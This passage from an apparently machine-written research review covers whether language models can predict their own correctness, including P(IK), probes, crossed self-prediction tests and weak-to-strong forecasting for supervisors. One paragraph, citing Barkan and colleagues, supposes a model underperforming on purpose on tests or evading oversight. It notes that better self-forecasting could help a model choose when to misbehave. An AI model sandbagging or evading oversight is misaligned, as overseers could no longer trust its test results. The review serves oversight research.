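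The forecasts also changed when the prompt contained relevant information, although the models had been trained only on questions without it. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average forecast, short ones more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them.

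The researchers added hints from worked solutions to GSM8K questions. P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of a correct solution. Hints from the model's own failed solutions produced lower P(IK) than correct hints, though they partly misled the model. Hints written for a different problem lowered P(IK). P(IK) therefore depends on more than the topic of the question.

### What the training teaches

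Kadavath and colleagues compared two models and found slight evidence that this training teaches a model more than how hard questions are in general. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined the training more closely in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, using ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first, so the researchers could measure a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave the correct option. They trained a probe, together with a small set of added weights, to predict this accuracy from the question and its options by minimising the squared error. The predictions are about the original model, because the copy with added weights could no longer answer questions. The researchers kept whole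 topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, out of the training data to test the predictions on unfamiliar topics.

Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. Some of the difference may come from the format, because the first figure is for percentages the models wrote and the second is for a probe.

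Yax and colleagues then compared the forecasts with the consistency of the model's answers, meaning how strongly it favours one option. If $q_j$ is the probability of option $j$ and there are $M$ options, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} q_j \log q_j$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. The following made-up example shows how consistency differs from accuracy.

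| Case | Probabilities, correct option first | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| The model is guessing | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The model makes the same error nearly every time | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A forecast based on consistency gives the same score to a correct answer the model knows and a wrong answer it consistently repeats. It also ranks the repeated error above a guess, even though the guess is more likely to be right. Sampling more answers wouldn't expose the error, because nearly all of them would repeat it.

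The trained forecasts had this weakness on unfamiliar topics. For Qwen3.5 9B on the medical questions, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were high on questions the model nearly always got right, but also on many it nearly always got wrong. They never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

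On arithmetic, the same model's forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), probably because the test problems closely resembled the training problems. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the forecasts followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across individual questions, the less a test question resembled its 100 nearest training questions, the more its forecast tended to match consistency instead of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

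The forecasts began to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. When the researchers moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The network computes its answer probabilities at the end, so the probe was probably not just copying them.

Yax and colleagues compare the tracking of accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer similar questions. Consistency is a property of the model's own state, but an outsider can also estimate it by sampling the model's answers repeatedly. Neither signal is therefore clear evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

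This limits how much such training can help a supervisor, who has to train the predictor on questions with known answers and then use it on questions without them. If the new questions are unlike the old ones, the forecast may mostly reflect how consistently the model answers. That is still useful when the model's errors vary between attempts, but it doesn't reveal an error the model makes every time. Yax and colleagues tested only small models on factual questions, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

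Consistency may also partly explain why hints change P(IK). A relevant article should make a model's answers both more accurate and more consistent, and either change would raise P(IK). A misleading hint could make the answers more consistent but wrong, which fits the finding that such hints partly fooled the model. Low consistency can also mislead, as it did on coding problems where larger models wrote varied programs that all worked.

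Models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer when sampled again. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and compared each answer with three more samples. All three samples repeated the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for the other, while the confidence stated with each answer reached 0.956 and 0.937. With so few errors the exact numbers mean little, but stated confidence evidently contained some information that agreement among a few samples missed.

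### Hard questions and failing attempts

Once a model starts to reason, its activations might show whether this particular attempt is going well, which a forecast from the question alone cannot do. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this with a probe on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The tests used artificial logic problems, in which the model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

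Researchers can easily mistake checking an answer for predicting whether it will be correct. In earlier versions of the study, Kirin let the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. In one set of problems, 56% of the answers already contained the correct conclusion by that point. The November 2026 revision therefore uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes attempts where a detector found an answer already stated.

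On the first set of problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline using the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. Differences in problem difficulty may explain part of the probe's score, since the number of proof steps and the length of the prompt together reached 0.686. On a second set of 1,164 harder problems, the probe scored 0.683, and a baseline that combined token probabilities with facts about the problem scored 0.681. Combining the probe with this baseline gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement over the baseline alone ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the probe may have added nothing. This was a demanding comparison for the probe, because the baseline included which option was correct, and a supervisor wouldn't know that.

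To test whether the probe was only detecting problem difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe therefore detected more than problem difficulty, at least on this task.

The probe may have been detecting rushed attempts. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the full second set, the wrong attempt reached its final answer sooner than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of these pairs but in only 52% of the others. A separate language model trained to read the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well, choosing correctly in 72% of the original 73 pairs, so a supervisor might be able to spot rushed attempts without access to the activations.

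The result has not clearly replicated elsewhere. The probe chose the right attempt in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K, and in 57% of 102 pairs on the logic problems with another version of Ouro. Chance could explain either result. When Kirin had several finished answers to each question, the early probe did not measurably improve a baseline that used the answers' length, token probabilities and agreement with one another. The probe's main advantage would be flagging an attempt before the model finishes it.

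### Forecasting before and after solving

If writing an answer helps a model judge whether the answer is right, a supervisor has to choose between an early forecast, which takes less compute, and a more accurate one made after the answer is written. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two forecasts for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models stated their probability of success before and after answering, on nine tests of factual recall, logic and maths.

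The later estimates were usually better calibrated and ranked answers better, but the improvements were mostly modest. They were largest on maths, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that aren't obvious from the question. For the two commercial models, the early estimates had an average AUROC of 0.61 on facts and maths and 0.73 on logic, where they ranked answers better than the later estimates did.

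Kale also trained probes on the open-weight models' activations from before and after the answer. At both points, the probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated estimates did, so the activations contained information about correctness that was missing from the estimates.

Kale then tried to use distillation to make the early probe more like the late one. Kale first trained the late probe on the marked answers, then trained a new probe to predict the late probe's probabilities instead of the right-or-wrong labels. The new probe reads only the activations from before the answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the five open-weight models.

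| Type of question | Early probe | Distilled early probe | Late probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Distillation closes between 53% and 72% of the gap in these averages. Kale estimates that it recovers 66% of the gap for facts, 59% for logic and 32% for maths. The two sets of figures may differ because Kale averages the share over individual models. Even the late probe ranks maths answers only moderately well, so there was less room for improvement in maths.

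The late estimates take 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute as the early ones because they require a full answer. An early estimate therefore saves little if the supervisor needs the answer anyway. The saving matters when the supervisor uses the estimate to decide whether the model should attempt the question.

Kale found that distilled probes beat ordinary early probes with as few as 25 training examples. However, the late probe that supplied their targets had learned from the full training set, so this doesn't mean that 25 marked answers are enough. The distilled probes transferred to new tests of the same type, but much less well between types, such as from facts to maths. Yax and colleagues also found that accuracy tracking transferred poorly.

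### Longer problems and whole tasks

Forecasts become more valuable as tasks get longer, because a failed attempt wastes more time and is harder to check. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, 2026) trained four Qwen3 models and two OLMo2 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to choose between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger system. They sampled five solutions to each training problem and counted a maths problem as solvable if at least one was right. Multiple-choice science questions needed at least three right solutions, because guessing is easier.

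The training can change the ability that the model is supposed to predict. Models fine-tuned to output only the correct choice kept on average 34% of their original performance on maths and 20% on science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded choices that matched the label and penalised those that didn't, left average performance roughly unchanged.

Yang and colleagues scored the choices with macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies problems it can solve and problems it can't. A perfect score is 1. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 4B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.80 on maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science. The maths score was slightly better than the 0.78 achieved by judging from the agreement among five finished answers. The model normally wrote a short explanation before choosing, but a version that chose first did about as well.

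The skill partly transferred to new subjects. Models trained on maths or science also became better at choosing which of 722 Python problems to attempt, and Qwen3 4B's score rose from 0.41 to as much as 0.63. Before training, Qwen3 4B attempted every coding problem. Afterwards it still attempted about 90% but solved 68% on a single try, so it probably remained overconfident. Each model's choices also followed its own success rate more closely than they followed an unrelated model's success rate, which suggests that the models had learned more than how difficult the problems were in general.

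Without such training, models overestimate their success even on single programming tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their success, although Claude models showed a trend towards less overconfidence.

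The researchers then offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for a working program and charging a dollar for a failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could complete about half of them. All the models stayed overconfident after seeing their failures, but some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to accept fewer contracts and made more money. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the forecasts were the main problem.

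Barkan and colleagues point out that models' poor forecasts of their own success also limit some risks. A model that tried to evade oversight or score below its real ability on a test would need to know what it could do. Training that helps a supervisor predict a model's failures could therefore also make the model better at choosing when to misbehave.

Progress on a task doesn't reliably correct overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and asked them to forecast their success again after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks by likelihood of success significantly better in their final estimates, made after submitting the work, than in their first. Models trained to reason did no better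 than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended P(IK) to whole tasks, using newer models and harder software problems. For each of 100 tasks, a model attempted a fix, and separate copies of the same model estimated the attempt's chance of success. One copy could inspect the code before the attempt, and another could inspect the finished fix, but neither could run the tests.

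| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the finished work didn't improve the ranking for any of the three models, whereas Kale usually found that it did on short questions. The table shows small declines, but with only 100 tasks they are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model raised its forecast from 45% to 82% after seeing the fix, but the fix failed.

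Estimates made during the work were not much more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% when it was a quarter of the way through to 17% when it was three quarters of the way through, but the drop was similar in successful and failed attempts. A supervisor who stopped the work when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded.

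Prompting the reviewing copy to look for bugs in the finished fix made its estimates less inflated. For GPT-5.2-Codex, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but the new prompt lowered estimates by about the same amount for working and failed fixes, so the model was no better at distinguishing them. For Claude Opus 4.5, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.24 and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although the AUROC gain could be due to chance.

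Consulting several models didn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs in finished fixes, the models agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

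## Whether a model knows more about its own correctness than another model does

Asking a model whether its own answers are correct makes most sense if it has privileged self-knowledge. If it has none, a supervisor loses nothing by using an outside predictor, which could be a small, inexpensive model that covers many target models. The supervisor then wouldn't have to rely on the target to report its own errors. But if the target does have such knowledge, an outside predictor will miss some errors that the target could have flagged.

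To check whether a model has learned more about itself than how hard questions are in general, researchers run crossed tests, in which two models each predict both models' correctness after training on the same records. The test has to run in both directions because one model may simply be the better predictor. If $S_{A \to B}$ is the AUROC with which model A predicts model B's correctness, the average self-advantage is

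$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(S_{A \to A} - S_{B \to A}) + (S_{B \to B} - S_{A \to B})\bigr]$$

If A is better at predicting both models, its advantage raises the first difference and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out.

### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with two 12-billion-parameter base models, A and B, that had the same architecture. One was pretrained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA, then looked at the test questions that only one of the models got right (650 for A and 826 for B).

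| Test questions | Mean forecast by A | Mean forecast by B |
|---|---|---|
| Right for A, wrong for B | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Right for B, wrong for A | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher forecasts to the questions it got right, so the forecasts reflected more than general difficulty. But the differences were only about 6 percentage points, and even on the questions that only A got right, A's average forecast for itself was below 50%. The table also doesn't show where the extra information came from. Each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, and another model with the same record could have learned which topics that model was good at.

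The crossed training addresses this problem. The researchers trained both models on A's record, and separately trained both on B's. The two starting models predicted A's correctness equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's correctness, starting from B gave 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. Averaged over the two targets, the self-advantage is about 0.013. Kadavath and colleagues call these results "mixed but encouraging". The results are weak evidence for self-knowledge, because an advantage appeared for only one of the two targets, on one trivia test, and the paper gives no error margins for it.

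### Two large models that predict each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) repeated the crossed test with much larger models, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. These have the same number of layers and the same layer width, so training should affect them in similar ways. Both models wrote free-form answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model with the answer key marked them. Each predictor trained on roughly 10,000 marked examples from one target. The researchers then tested it on about 3,500 other questions, using as its prediction the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the target's answer was correct.

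In a second version, the predictor saw only the question and the target's name and had to say whether the target would answer correctly.

| Predictor and target | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
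| Llama predicts Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether either model's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%. A predictor that sees an answer can work out its own and compare the two, so a more knowledgeable model catches more errors, whichever model made them. Qwen's greater knowledge could therefore hide any self-knowledge Llama has.

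Qwen loses most of its advantage when it isn't given Llama's answer, because it then has nothing to check. The information that Canberra is the capital of Australia helps a predictor reject the answer "Sydney", but it doesn't show whether Llama would have given that answer. The predictor has to rely on what it has learned about which questions Llama tends to miss. When predicting its own correctness, Llama could also use any access it has to its own knowledge.

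Without the answers, the two predictors performed almost equally well. Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy, where Llama scored 77.6% at predicting itself and Qwen scored 78.2% at predicting Llama. But Llama is right about 78% of the time, so a predictor that called every answer right would have done equally well. AUROC is more informative here. On that measure, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen's correctness, and also slightly better at predicting Llama's. The average advantage of predicting oneself is again about 0.013.

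Two pairs of smaller models in the same paper have average self-advantages of 0.009 and 0.005 without the answers. All these averages are positive, which suggests self-knowledge, but they are too small to be convincing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.719 at predicting itself in one set of results and 0.730 in another, so repeating an experiment can change a score by about as much as these advantages.

When the predictors could see the answers, the average self-advantage was slightly negative: about −0.02 for the large pair and −0.01 for a pair with 7 and 8 billion parameters. This fits the earlier finding that models have more trouble judging their own answers than judging the answers of smaller models.

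Training might also have hidden an initial self-advantage. To check this, Xiao and colleagues asked five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, without that training, to judge their own and each other's answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with AUROCs from 0.794 to 0.844, and its lowest score was for its own answers. Gemma3-4B also did worst on its own answers, at 0.587. Mistral-7B did best on its own, at 0.633, but all four other models judged Mistral's answers better than Mistral did.

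### A predictor trained on eight models' records

Xiao and colleagues then asked whether a predictor could learn from many models at once. They trained Qwen3-8B on the MMLU answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama3-70B and Qwen3-8B itself. Each training example contained a question, the name of the model that answered it, its answer and whether that answer was correct. They used the same test questions for every model, so the predictor could not have seen another model's answer to a test question during training.

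This general predictor had an AUROC of 0.849 when predicting Llama3-70B's correctness, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). However, this compares a trained predictor with an untrained self-report. The paper's other results allow a fairer comparison with a version of Llama trained on its own record.

| Predictor of Llama3-70B's correctness | Records used in training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
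| Llama3-70B, P(True) | None | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B's | 0.029 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama3-70B's | 0.029 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-8B | Eight models' | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B's | 0.029 | 0.875 |

Training Llama on its own record closes 77% of the gap between its P(True) and the general predictor. Training the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the same record instead adds 0.015, and including the other seven models' records adds the remaining 0.046.

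Even the trained comparison slightly favours the general predictor, which had eight times as many training examples. When Xiao and colleagues let predictors of Llama3.1-8B train until they stopped improving, the general predictor's lead over one trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. Longer training explains some of the benefit, but probably not all of it.

The trained comparison is still encouraging for oversight, because Qwen3-8B judged the answers of the much larger Llama3-70B at least as well as Llama3-70B itself could. But the two models may differ less in ability than in size, since Qwen3-8B belongs to a later generation and may know nearly as much about MMLU subjects. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest score in the table after training on Llama's record alone, so the predictor's own knowledge matters.

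Training on other models' records can also help a model predict whether its own answers are correct. Qwen3-8B's predictions about its own answers had an AUROC of 0.835 after training on its own record, and 0.867 after training on all eight models' records.

The researchers also tested the general predictor on two models that had no records in its training data. On Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the predictor's AUROC was 0.877, slightly above the 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's own P(True) without training. Training raised Llama3-70B's score by 0.2, so a version of Qwen3-32B trained on its own record might well overtake the general predictor. The predictor's lead was much larger on the small Phi-3-mini, at 0.876 against 0.643.

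Better ranking lets a system answer more questions at the same error rate. Xiao and colleagues withheld Llama3-70B's least certain answers until no more than 5% of the rest were wrong. With the general predictor, the system could answer 30.0% more questions than with Llama's P(True), and 10.8% more than with a predictor trained on a single model's record. The 10.8% gain is the fairer measure of what the additional records contribute.

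### What the question, the answer and its wording contribute

Xiao and colleagues tested what these predictors rely on by training versions that received less of the target's response. The table gives each version's AUROC on MMLU for predicting whether Llama3.1-8B's answers are correct.

| What the predictor saw | Trained on one model's record | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
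| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Chance is 0.5, so most of the predictors' ability to rank answers came from the question alone. A predictor can learn which types of question the target tends to get wrong. Seeing the chosen letter added 0.071 for the general predictor, which could then use its own knowledge to judge whether the answer was right. The full text added another 0.038, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to phrasing, since a hesitant answer is more likely to be wrong. But the full text often includes the target's reasoning, so some of the gain may come from spotting mistakes in it.

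The predictor's AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847 when it was trained without the target model's name, on just the question and the chosen letter. It must have relied mainly on knowledge of the subject and of which questions are hard for models in general. Subject knowledge would help a supervisor less on questions that the predictor can't answer itself.

The general predictor's ranking also transferred to a new test better than its probabilities did. After training on MMLU, it had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, about the same as the 0.895 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA. However, its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other predictor. Xiao and colleagues corrected the probabilities by fitting a curve that converts them into observed success rates. Fitting the curve on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 marked answers, lowered ECE to 0.031 and left the ranking unchanged.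 The correction takes little work if a supervisor can mark several hundred answers from the new task.

### Why predicting behaviour is different

The strongest evidence that models have some privileged access to themselves comes from predictions of behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character of their response to a given prompt, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same kind of examples, and tested all of them on new datasets.

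Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so differences in general ability can't explain the advantage. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself.

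In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself before.

However, the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

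Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation, in which a model internally works out the start of its response and then identifies the feature in question. This would explain the failures on long responses, which a model can't work out in a single step.

Self-simulation can reveal what a model would answer, but not whether the answer is true. Binder and colleagues note this difference themselves: a feature such as the second character depends only on the model's output, while correctness also depends on facts that the model may have wrong. A simple model of the predictor shows why this matters. Suppose the target gives answer $a$ with probability $q(a)$, and the predictor believes with probability $b(a)$ that $a$ is correct. The predictor's forecast of the target's success is then

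$$\hat{p} = \sum_a q(a)\,b(a)$$

Self-simulation gives the target a better estimate of $q$ but does not improve $b$. If the target's probability that each answer is correct equals its probability of giving that answer, then $b = q$ and its forecast is $\sum_a q(a)^2$. This is the probability that two of its sampled answers agree, so the forecast measures consistency rather than accuracy.

For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer "Sydney" 90% of the time and "Canberra" 10% of the time. It would forecast its own success at $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, although it is right only 10% of the time. An outsider that knows the capital is Canberra, but wrongly thinks the model will say so 40% of the time, would forecast 40%. This is much closer to the truth, even though the outsider knows less about the model's behaviour.

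Once the predictor can see the answer, it no longer needs to estimate $q$, so self-simulation can't help. The findings of Binder and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues. A model can predict its own words much better than other models can, yet have almost no advantage in predicting whether those words are correct.

If self-prediction has an advantage, it may be easier to find on unfamiliar topics, where the target's record is less useful. Yax and colleagues found that forecasts on such topics relied more on the model's own consistency, which they call a "first-person" signal. The crossed tests by Kadavath and Xiao trained and tested each predictor on the same benchmark, so they could have missed such an advantage.

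### Replies on self-prediction

Later studies disagree about how general the behavioural advantage is. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for how similar two models' predictions are, which Binder and colleagues did not do in this way, and finds no privileged access to linguistic knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that a stronger Qwen model explained Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although one other pair of models showed a self-advantage on one task. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses the behaviour of other models as a baseline instead of training an imitator, and concludes that what models say about themselves is generic.

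*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the view that a model knows things about itself that other models don't. It compares a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model in a different family that gave the same answer. In every family studied, the model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger.

The dispute is partly about what counts as introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires a model to report on its own state better than another model could from the same prompt and output. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add the stricter condition that the model must represent its internal states as such, not only use them to produce an answer. They accept that Binder and colleagues' experiments show privileged access but point out that self-simulation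 wouldn't meet this stricter condition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the evidence as showing that models are better at modelling themselves, but not that they are aware of how they process information.

This distinction matters less for oversight, because a supervisor can use an accurate confidence score whether it comes from introspection or simulation. It matters more whether a model's access to itself improves its predictions of correctness, which two studies from 2026 tested directly.

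In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) studied 20 commercial and open-weight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model to say, yes or no, whether it could answer each question in six tests of facts, law, maths and scientific coding. When one model was confident and another was not, the confident model was only slightly more likely to do better. On most of the tests, even this small effect disappeared when the two models had similar accuracy.

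Maths was the exception, but Moran and Whiting traced the effect to reasoning models that solved the problem when asked about their confidence, so their confidence reflected an actual attempt. A supervisor could still use this confidence, but obtaining it would take about as much computation as getting the answer.

The researchers also compared selected models' confidence, measured as the share of "yes" answers when each was asked 20 times, with the average confidence of all the models. The group average predicted the selected model's success better in six of seven comparisons and nearly tied in the seventh. On general-knowledge questions, the AUROC for predicting Claude 3 Haiku's success was 0.750 for the group and 0.622 for Haiku itself. For GPT-4o, it was 0.751 for the group and 0.731 for the model itself. Averaging many models cancels some of their errors, so a single outside model might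 not have done as well. None of the models had trained on their records, and yes-or-no answers may hide finer differences in confidence.

Models may agree about difficulty partly because they rely on how well known a subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) finds that the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed a subject's fame more closely than whether they knew the particular fact, while Claude's followed both about equally. Among questions on obscure subjects, whether a model knew the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in its confidence. Another model can judge fame just as well, so confidence based on fame would give a model little advantage in predicting its own correctness.

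### A small advantage on facts

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like those by Xiao and colleagues can hide real self-knowledge. The models it tested were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. So if Gemma's activations contain private information about whether Gemma will succeed, that information will usually predict Llama's success too. An outside predictor could then do well without knowing anything specific about Llama.

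To test this, the researchers trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B as these models read a question. Each probe predicted whether the model it was reading, or a different one, would answer correctly. Across all the questions, probes on a model's own activations had no reliable advantage in predicting its correctness over the best probe on another model's activations. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where one model's success no longer suggests that the other succeeded too.

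On these questions, a model's own probe did better than another model's for facts but not for maths. The result held when the larger Qwen3-32B was added. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another test of factual knowledge, each of the four models had a statistically significant self-advantage, with AUROC gains of 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in deeper ones, which fits the idea that the probe detects whether the model has retrieved the fact. In maths, difficulty may depend more on the structure of the problem, which is available to any model.

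The advantage is real but of limited use, because even a model's own probe did little better than guessing on these questions. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 was 6.8% of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score, which implies that the outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging gave larger gains, up to 0.081, but the scores remained low.

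The choice of questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. When exactly one model is right, any private information about the outside model's own success points to the wrong prediction for the target. Some of the gap may therefore come from this misleading information rather than from helpful information in the target. Either explanation requires activations to contain something specific to the model, so the result is still evidence for privileged information, but the size of the benefit to a supervisor is harder to judge.

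A developer with access to the target's activations could train a probe to read this information without asking the target for its confidence. An outside supervisor who sees only text could not do this, but the probe results from Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the supervisor could predict the target's correctness nearly as well on the full sets of questions, where models mostly get the same questions right and wrong.

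## Predicting a larger model's success from the question alone

If models mostly get the same questions right and wrong, a small model may contain enough information to predict whether a much larger model will answer a question correctly, even when the small model can't answer it. A supervisor could make this prediction for every question with little compute and without access to the larger model's activations or token probabilities. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested such predictions with 15 open-access models as predictors, two stronger models as targets and six benchmarks.

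### How the probe works

The small model only reads the question. As it does so, it produces an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. A light probe then turns the embedding into a probability. The method has four steps:

1. Give the target model questions with known answers, and mark each of its answers as right or wrong.
2. Run the small model on the same questions and save the embedding of each one.
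3. Train the probe to predict the target's marks from the embeddings, leaving the small model unchanged.
4. For a new question, compute the embedding and read off the probe's forecast. The target doesn't need to run.

The simplest probe for such a task is logistic regression. If $h(x)$ is the small model's embedding of question $x$, the forecast is

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

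Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the same cross-entropy loss as P(IK) training, averaged over $N$ marked questions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[c_i \log \hat{p}(x_i) + (1-c_i)\log(1-\hat{p}(x_i))\bigr]$$

Here $c_i$ records whether the target, not the small model, answered correctly. Training takes much less compute than for P(IK), because logistic regression on Llama 3 8B embeddings has only about 4,100 parameters.

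With embeddings from Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU. Suppose a target model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and the forecast scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A supervisor who checked the 200 answers with the lowest scores would find about 112 errors at an AUROC of 0.834 and about 66 at 0.643, compared with about 40 when checking 200 answers at random.

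Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the target's accuracy improves when a system keeps only the questions with high forecasts. The largest improvement was 17.9%, but there are 180 possible combinations of the 15 predictors, two targets and six benchmarks, so a typical gain may be much smaller.

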